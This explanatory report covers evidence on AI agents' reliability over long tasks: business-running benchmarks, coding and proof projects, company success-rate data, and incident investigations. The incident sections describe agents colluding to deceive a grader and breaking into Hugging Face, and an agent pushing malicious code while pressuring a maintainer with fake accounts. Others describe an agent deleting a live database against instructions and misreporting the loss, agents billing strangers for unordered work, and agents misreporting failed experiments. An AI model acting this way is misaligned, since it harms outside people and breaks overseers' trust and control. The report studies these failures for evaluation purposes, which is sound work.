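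All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totaled $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business because it spent more on advertising. Ranking by losses therefore favors agents that do very little. Few human founders make a profit in three days either, so the losses are weak evidence about how the agents would do over a year.

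The agents' conduct is more informative. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which seven agents each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers. After Qwen 3.8 reached its limit for sending emails, it billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices itself. In its reasoning, the model called this "a legitimate sales action". The researchers stopped the run and voided the invoices.

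Most of the agents spent most of the time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. A 72-hour run may therefore contain only a few hours of work, which makes it poor evidence that an agent can work for 72 hours.

### MirrorCode: weeks of programming

The best evidence that agents can finish very long tasks comes from work that a computer can check. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and run its own version against a set of visible tests. The agent passes only if its program's output is identical to the original's on every test, including hidden ones, which average 34% of the total.

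*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced its first results in April as evidence that AI can do "some weeks-long coding tasks". Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The later Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI, but this is a wide estimate, not a measured time. The best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so none strictly passed, although most users would never notice the difference.

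Epoch AI chose the programs and took the tests from the programs' own test suites, real-world data and examples written with the help of language models. Nobody helped the agents during a run. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI used a simple scaffold with context compression, which probably does little harm here because an agent that forgets how a command should behave can run the original program again.

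The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Some of those failures may come from the token budget. According to Epoch AI's April summary, which axisofordinary (2026) reposted in *Links for 2026-04-12*, agents were still making progress on harder programs when they ran out of tokens.

The programs are public, so models may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation, and agents rebuilt several programs that showed none and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore can't account for all the successes, but it may have helped.

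### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics allows even stricter checking. Proof checkers such as Lean read a proof written as code and reject it if any step doesn't follow. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents began writing such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They finished in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they proved 30,300 theorems and that the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

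People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's technical account, they wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They needed to check the statements because Lean can confirm that a statement follows from others, but not that it is the one the project needs. A correct proof of a useless theorem would have wasted time, but it couldn't have made the final result wrong. The goal concerns only whole numbers, so a mathematician can read it and check that it means what it should.

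The checker is software, so a fault in it can make even exact feedback wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a Lean feature that runs compiled code. The fault allowed the security company to "prove" any statement, including Fermat's. Lean's developers fixed it within days, and it doesn't affect the argument in Claude's proof.

Mathematicians had proved the theorem long before, so the agents had a known route to follow, though they had to fill in an enormous amount of detail. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, argues in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

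### Whether feedback explains the difference

Fast, exact feedback is one explanation for the contrast between the Fermat proof and the shops. An agent writing a proof soon learns whether the checker accepts it, but an agent setting the price of a drink has to judge that price from several weeks of sales, which the weather and the season also affect.

Because errors compound, exact checking could matter a great deal. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be practically zero. For even a 50% chance of a sound proof, the error rate per theorem would have to be below about one in 43,000. With a proof checker, an agent that writes a faulty proof loses only the time it takes to try again. Rahman and colleagues' audit fits this explanation too, since agents recovered from mistakes far more often in software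 repair, where tests exposed them, than in command-line work.

But exact feedback isn't enough. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, built the platform behind the Fermat proof and describes it in *Prove2Me* (2026). The platform splits a theorem into small statements and records which depend on which. Earlier attempts without it failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work, although the proof checker would have rejected a bad step just as reliably. If those attempts used the same model, the platform made the difference. The record of dependencies may also explain why dozens of agents cooperated here when smaller teams left safety problems to one another, because a missing theorem stays on the list until some agent proves it. In MirrorCode, agents also get exact feedback on every program and still fail on the most complex ones.

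Exact feedback isn't always necessary, either. The leading models in Vending-Bench 2 keep a business going for a simulated year even though suppliers lie and sales are noisy. Better models seem to have removed most of the collapses there. The early models in the first version also often had the feedback they needed. The helper agent correctly reported that the goods weren't in storage, but the main agent drew the wrong conclusion.

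Training is another possible cause. AI companies train their models heavily on tasks a program can grade, as METR has pointed out, so a model may be better at proofs and code before a run starts. In that case, adding a checker to unfamiliar work would help less than the feedback explanation predicts. In METR's tests, models also do worse on tasks that need judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, but the tasks in that study differ from MirrorCode in both feedback and training.

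Unlike the proof, the shops also expose agents to people who try to talk them into accepting worse prices. An agent can't take back an email to a stranger the way it can discard a failed proof, and its work has no clear end because a shop can always make more money. The successful projects all had feedback, reversibility, a known route and no hostile people, so comparing them with the shops can't show how much each factor mattered.

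Researchers could separate some of them by running MirrorCode with the visible tests removed, or by giving agents in the vending simulation an immediate message explaining why the shelves are empty. Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance, the daily fee and the memory size, but not the feedback. Removing the fee did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales, and the agent often waited for the next day, so a change that seems to make the job easier can have other effects.

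The feedback explanation suggests that an agent migrating the database can repair most copying mistakes, because row counts and trial queries reveal them quickly. But no test in those two days will reveal that a program that runs once a month depends on the old database. Success on MirrorCode is therefore some evidence that the agent will copy the data correctly, but very little evidence that it will find such a dependency.

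### Few runs and selective reporting

The small number of runs limits all of these conclusions. Andon Labs ran each of its newest models six times in the simulation. If none of six runs collapses, the true rate of collapse could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1%, Andon Labs would need about 300 runs without a collapse. At the prices it reports, those runs would cost about $31,000 with GPT-6 Sol and about $243,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI makes three attempts at each MirrorCode task on its leaderboard, and the Fermat proof is a single success.

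Selective publication can make agents look more or less reliable than they are. Anthropic sells the model that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so it had good reason to announce the proof, but a company has less reason to announce a proof attempt that its agents abandoned after three weeks. DAPLab mentions that earlier attempts failed, but nobody can calculate a success rate without the total number of attempts at comparable theorems. With shops, press coverage favours failures, because an agent that orders a live fish gets more attention than one that sells crisps at a profit. Project Vend is more useful here than most of the reports because Anthropic published both its losses and its later profits, although the company was changing the agent while measuring it.

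## Records of agents at work: company data and tests on real jobs

Most agents do ordinary jobs that nobody writes about, unlike unusual projects such as running a shop or proving a famous theorem, which their owners watch closely. AI companies have records of ordinary jobs because their own researchers use agents all day, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures from these records. Agents succeed much less often on this work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

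### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. A task is a piece of work that a member of the research organisation gives to a coding agent. Its length is an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people doing the work. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that reviews the work, decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

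In November, OpenAI published another *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

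METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts about 70% success in the middle of the shorter band and 61% in the middle of the longer one. OpenAI's agents, presumably using newer models, did worse in October.

The two measures treat help differently, though. METR's tasks need no help, while many real requests leave out something the agent needs, and even one clarification counts as an intervention. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that were still true in October, agents would have completed more than 70% of these tasks with help allowed. The share that needed help has probably fallen as agents improved, so the figure may be lower. A company whose engineers can answer the agent's questions should expect a higher success rate than one that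 leaves the agent alone overnight.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because it describes what the system can do with direction, while the success rate measures how dependably it works without any.

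### Different kinds of work

The average also hides large differences between jobs. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. At those rates, a team that gave its agents equal numbers of each would see 52% success. Switching to four monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise the rate to 68% with no change in the agents.

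Even the 79% is hard to interpret, because if most training runs are healthy, an agent that always reported no problem would usually be right. A company that wants to use agents for monitoring needs to know how many real problems they miss, which an overall success rate doesn't measure.

The researchers still value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

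These opinions are compatible because an unreliable agent can still save time if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. Delegating the task, checking the result, and redoing the work after a failure takes the researcher about 2.1 hours on average. This calculation doesn't apply to the database migration, where the company can't simply discard a failed attempt. Heavy use of agents is therefore good evidence that they are useful, but weak evidence that they are reliable enough to work unchecked.

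### A gap of 33 times

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company records with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam used the November report for OpenAI and the Gemini 4 Argon model card (a short technical description) for Google. For each company, Naam divided a forecast of the 80% time horizon by the company's internal 80% horizon.

The forecasts in the first row of the table below are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not on METR's tests of these models. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, which Naam converted into a METR-style horizon. The second row uses *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and the third uses the strongest models available on September 1.

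| Source of the forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the strongest models (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and about 9 minutes for Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). If the first row uses the same internal figures, the converted benchmark horizons are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model and 6.2 hours for Google's.

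OpenAI's published success rates support the 12-minute figure. If the two bands are represented by their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the October rates has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is only a rough check, because it uses two points, both well below 80%.

The benchmarks are more useful than a multiple of 33 suggests. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate difference in success rates becomes a very large difference in horizons. On a task of 6.6 hours, Naam's converted benchmark figure predicts 80% success, while the curve through OpenAI's results gives about 33%. An error of 47 percentage points is still serious, but it is easier to use than the multiple. A company that expected one task in five to fail would see about two in three fail.

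### How firm the benchmark side is

The conversion from the index is the weakest part of the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure is well beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. If the slope of METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 also applied to newer models, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 66 hours. METR has no tasks that could confirm either figure.

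A cruder method gives a somewhat smaller gap. METR's estimates imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, METR's recent rate, the best models would have reached about 4.2 hours by October, 21 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Both methods show a gap, but its size depends on the method.

A single score also hides differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. METR's tasks are mostly software, so converting the overall score to a time horizon would probably overestimate the model's horizon. Scores also change from one report to another. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, but *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts it level with Gemini 4 Argon at 166.

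Errors in METR's human times also matter. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error, which alone would put the multiple for OpenAI between 14 and 76.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections: that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the multiples of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI and Google with the strongest models from any company. It can't explain the multiples of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with the forecast for a matching model.

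Impossible tasks are a bigger problem. A researcher may ask an agent to rescue an experiment that nobody could rescue, whereas METR's tasks have a known solution or at least an expert's estimate of how long a solution would take. If 15% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the same two-point curve would give an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes instead of 16. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length, so the measured horizon would be zero.

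OpenAI's figures also lack a human success rate for comparison. People in METR's tests completed only about half of the 90-minute tasks they attempted, so their 80% horizon was also short. A fair test would give researchers some of the delegated tasks, with the same written requests and no one to ask about them.

The worker's familiarity with the code also affects the comparison. METR times newcomers to a project, but OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the company's code. If a newcomer needed eight hours for work that takes an insider three, as in the earlier example, OpenAI's internal horizon would be 2.7 times longer by METR's standard, and the multiple would fall from 33 to about 12.

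But much of the difference in context is real. An agent at OpenAI has to find out how the company's systems work and what the researcher meant, and agents deployed at other companies will have to do the same. Naam also attributes part of the gap to automatic grading, which METR acknowledges favours clear-cut tasks. Adjusting the multiple until the gap disappears would be wrong, because some of the gap is forecast error that a company needs to know about.

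### Progress at 50% and at 80%

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. OpenAI's success rates suggest how this could happen while the agents improved quickly. The two-point method, applied to the March figures, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon had grown only to 16 minutes.

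The reason is that the October curve is flatter. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the curve implies that they still failed a fair number of short ones. The slope is very uncertain because it rests on only two bands, and if it had been the same in both months, the two horizons would have grown by the same factor. A company should therefore not conclude that high reliability has stalled, and it has even less reason to assume that the 80% or 99% horizon grows as fast as the better-known 50% horizon.

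### Epoch AI's own jobs

Company records cover only the tasks people chose to delegate. Epoch AI avoided this problem by selecting jobs its own staff do regularly and giving all of them to AI. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged their output by the standards it applies to its employees.

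*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI could hand the task over only if a model scored 100%. The models did not meet that standard, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had finished and produced a report would have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and put too much information in it,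 although it had many examples to follow.

An average score of 65% can't be converted into a success rate. Errors compound across requirements as they do across stages. If a model met each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 36% of tasks without a fault. Real requirements are not independent, but an average score can still approach 100% long before a company can stop checking the work.

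The six models that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest ECI scores. This is strong evidence that a model with a high ECI score can still do unacceptable work for this employer.

Eleven tasks, however, are too few to estimate a general failure rate. A model that fails all of 11 randomly chosen tasks could still succeed at up to 24% of similar ones (at 95% confidence). Epoch AI's tasks were also not chosen at random. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are the ones AI can't yet do, so the results make AI look less useful at Epoch AI than it is. The employee standard is also strict for a first draft, since managers return human work for revision too.

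### Running time and interventions

OpenAI's agents now work far more hours than its researchers. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. In the November report, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, so nobody could have watched every step.

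Running time doesn't measure reliability. An agent that monitors a training run may spend most of the day waiting, and one that is stuck on a faulty command can run just as long as one that is making progress.

The number of interruptions doesn't give a failure rate either. Suppose users interrupt 10 of 100 runs, six because the agent made a mistake and four because they changed their minds. If another 15 runs fail without anyone noticing, the interruption rate is 10% but the failure rate is 21%. More careful users might catch 12 of those 15 failures. Interruptions would rise to 22%, but fewer bad results would go into use. A falling interruption rate can mean that agents have improved or that people have stopped checking.

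Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task, according to The Rundown AI, if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. If the engineer catches a fault at that point, the company gets a good result from an agent that would have failed alone. The 26% therefore describes how people and Claude divide the work. The other 74% isn't a failure rate, because people may have led those tasks for many reasons besides Claude failing at them.

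Reading individual runs can reveal problems that such totals miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped with hard problems but also gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, and paused access to the model.

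### What the records leave out

People choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices affect the measured success rate. Once researchers learn that an agent is good at monitoring and poor at serving code, they can give it more monitoring, and its success rate rises. OpenAI cautions that this may explain part of the improvement between March and October. But people also delegate harder work when agents succeed. OpenAI's September report found that its researchers were giving agents more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the measured rate and hide some of the agents' progress. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

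A company that uses such data to decide whether to automate a new kind of work will probably expect too much of the agents. The success rate comes from tasks that people thought worth giving to an agent, and they may have had good reason not to delegate the new work. To estimate how well agents would do it, the company could take a random sample of its tasks, including ones its staff would normally keep, and run agents on all of them in a safe copy of its systems.

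People also repair mistakes without leaving a record. If the engineer in the migration notices some duplicate orders and deletes them by hand, the agent's log still ends with a successful copy. OpenAI's classifier looks for evidence of the true outcome, so it should catch some of these cases, but not corrections that leave no trace in the material it examines.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier can't judge 30% of tasks and finds 46% success among the rest. The rate for all tasks could be from 32%, if every unclear case failed, to 62%, if every one succeeded. Unclear cases may well include many abandoned jobs, but some may be successes where a researcher got a good answer and closed the session.

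Work counted as a success can later turn out to be wrong. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. A count of successes made on the day of release would have needed correcting within 24 hours. Mathematicians were examining those results in public, but a fault in a company's internal code can go unnoticed for much longer.

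Finally, the companies decide which records to publish. A company may want to show investors that its agents do a lot of research, and to show regulators that people are still in control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model in Naam's comparison, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved where parts of it are becoming automated. Anthropic let METR assess its internal progress but redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam could make the comparison for OpenAI and Google but not for Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed data.

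The staff of AI companies are also unusual users. They know the models well, and the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. A company with a smaller budget and less experienced staff might get worse results on the same tasks. But its tasks may be easier than AI research, so its figure could be higher or lower than OpenAI's 46%.

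## Incident reports: what serious failures show about earlier tests

A success rate such as OpenAI's 46% reveals little about break-ins and deleted databases because they are so rare. Most of the evidence about them comes from incident reports, which companies and outside investigators write after a serious failure.

One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen and shows the conditions in which it did. It can't show which of those conditions were necessary, and it can't give a failure rate, which also requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish the models, safeguards and other conditions involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour.

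### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work, according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and got into its production systems.

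The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

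OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate containers to keep them apart, but the containers shared a package store from which agents install software. One agent with an impossible task noticed other agents using the store and found a way to leave messages there. On the evening of July 8, it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted messages, and about 1,200 eventually did.

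The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But the benchmark's paper led them to believe that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They started several joint projects to deceive this grader, and one of these led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't actually using a grader that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

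Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Their reasoning shows they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

The details are less certain than the main events. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and it made errors and was also one of the models in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, though METR found only small tests of the method. Hugging Face had independently reported the break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and notified the police.

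### What a short test would have missed

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent given such a task can pass only by cheating. Well-made benchmarks avoid this problem. Terminal-Bench, for example, includes a reference solution for every task. But removing impossible tasks also removes a condition that made cheating attractive here, and people do give agents impossible tasks at work.

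The number of agents mattered too. Suppose an agent opens a channel to the others in one run out of 10,000. A test of 300 runs would have about a 3% chance of including such a run, whereas a test of 30,000 would have about a 95% chance. Once the channel exists, the runs are no longer independent. Testing one agent at a time can measure how often an agent opens such a channel, but not how often it joins one that hundreds of others have already joined.

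The first successful intrusion came a little over two days after the first message. A six-hour test would have ended while the agents were still exchanging ideas about their tasks. Not every agent had to run for the whole period, because their shared storage kept the messages for longer than many agents' own memories lasted. The agent that wrote the first message later passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget and went on to organise hundreds of others.

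Finally, the agents found routes from the package store to the open internet. In a sealed container with no shared services, they would have had nowhere to meet and no outside target. Nobody has published an experiment that removes these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear whether a smaller group, or one with solvable tasks, would have done the same.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

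Two weeks later, AISI found a similar problem in its own cybersecurity tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI conducted 122 runs with seven models on two simulated company networks between July 25 and 28. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. The most serious run lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). In that run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted.

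Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. Because AISI kept records of all its runs, we can calculate the model's rate for this incident, which is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The interval assumes the runs were independent, which is doubtful because agents shared accounts across runs.

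The 21% rate also applies only to unusual conditions, so a company can't apply it to an agent that answers customers. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks were misconfigured and had no apparent solution, as in many of the ExploitGym runs, and that nobody had told the agents not to deceive people.

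### Replaying one event many times

An evaluator can learn more from a single incident by restarting the agent many times from the moment before the failure and counting how often it fails again. The evaluator can also change one fact about the situation and see whether the failure rate changes.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed a run in which an agent had submitted malicious code. They took the compressed summary from just before the submission, removed some misleading wording and had the agent continue. Another model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of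 clarification, or 225 for each of ten models.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. If the replays were independent, the true rate of continuing in that situation is probably at least 89%. When the researchers also added a section to the summary explicitly telling the agent not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays (12%). An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the agent could have inferred one.

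The researchers also asked the models directly about the attack. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, yet it continued the attack when it resumed the work. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although for some it nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. A company therefore can't find out how an agent will behave during a long job by describing a situation and asking the agent what would be right.

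The replay rate is conditional, like the pass rate of a stage tested from a checkpoint. It applies to an agent that has already spent many hours on the task and is about to submit malicious code. Only 9 of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs involved any unsanctioned action. More replays would make the estimate for this situation more precise, but would not show how often agents get into similar situations.

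### From one scenario to a hundred

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to test whether the behaviour extended beyond this case. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and gave the agent a permitted target. The table shows how often each model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Language model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
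|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 carried out an attack, but their reasoning differed. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles, and the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are higher. A forecast based on GPT-5.5's zero rate would have been far too low for both. The 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

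AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on these scenarios before the model's release and published the result in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The July incident had become a repeatable test that could inform decisions about later models.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. If it believes that its targets are simulated, it may attack because it thinks nobody can be hurt, which would make the test overstate the risk. The test would understate the risk if the model held back, as it may when it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

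Both problems affected the AISI scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be being tested in only 2% of runs, but newer Claude models, which attacked much less, considered this far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues consider their data insufficient to separate these two explanations.

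An evaluator also can't dismiss an attack just because the model thought it was in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. When the researchers later asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid reason the researchers catalogued, across all the models, supported the conclusion that would let the agent carry on. This belief also occurs in real work. OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

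### An ordinary deletion

Most companies will never run thousands of agents on hacking tasks, so a failure in ordinary software work is closer to their situation. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, described one in posts on X in July 2025. He was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting software, and had told it to make no more changes without permission. On the ninth day of the project, the agent deleted the live database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with the platform's restore function.

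When Lemkin asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour. Lemkin's posts don't show whether the scaffold dropped the instruction when it shortened the conversation, as happened in the later experiment with the email inbox, or the agent still had the instruction in its context and ignored it.

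But they do show that the failure required few unusual conditions: one agent, a database that kept its state between sessions, a rule that existed only in the conversation, and permission to delete. The database migration has all four. A benchmark that starts every run from a fresh container would have included neither the nine days of history nor anything of value to delete. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if the agent repeats the mistake.

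### Surprises and warning signs

OpenAI had the most warning. The contents list of its technical report on the incident includes a section on agents OpenAI had found communicating through the package store in May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the store, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the flaw the agents had used, and moved to a new, empty store. It restarted the experiments on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating through the new store. The new runs still combined impossible tasks, large budgets and shared storage.

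METR had already found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, according to Bright Defense's *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Attacks Hugging Face*. That result made it likely that some agents would try to cheat on ExploitGym, but it gave no indication that hundreds would organise to do so. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled a personal account of the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

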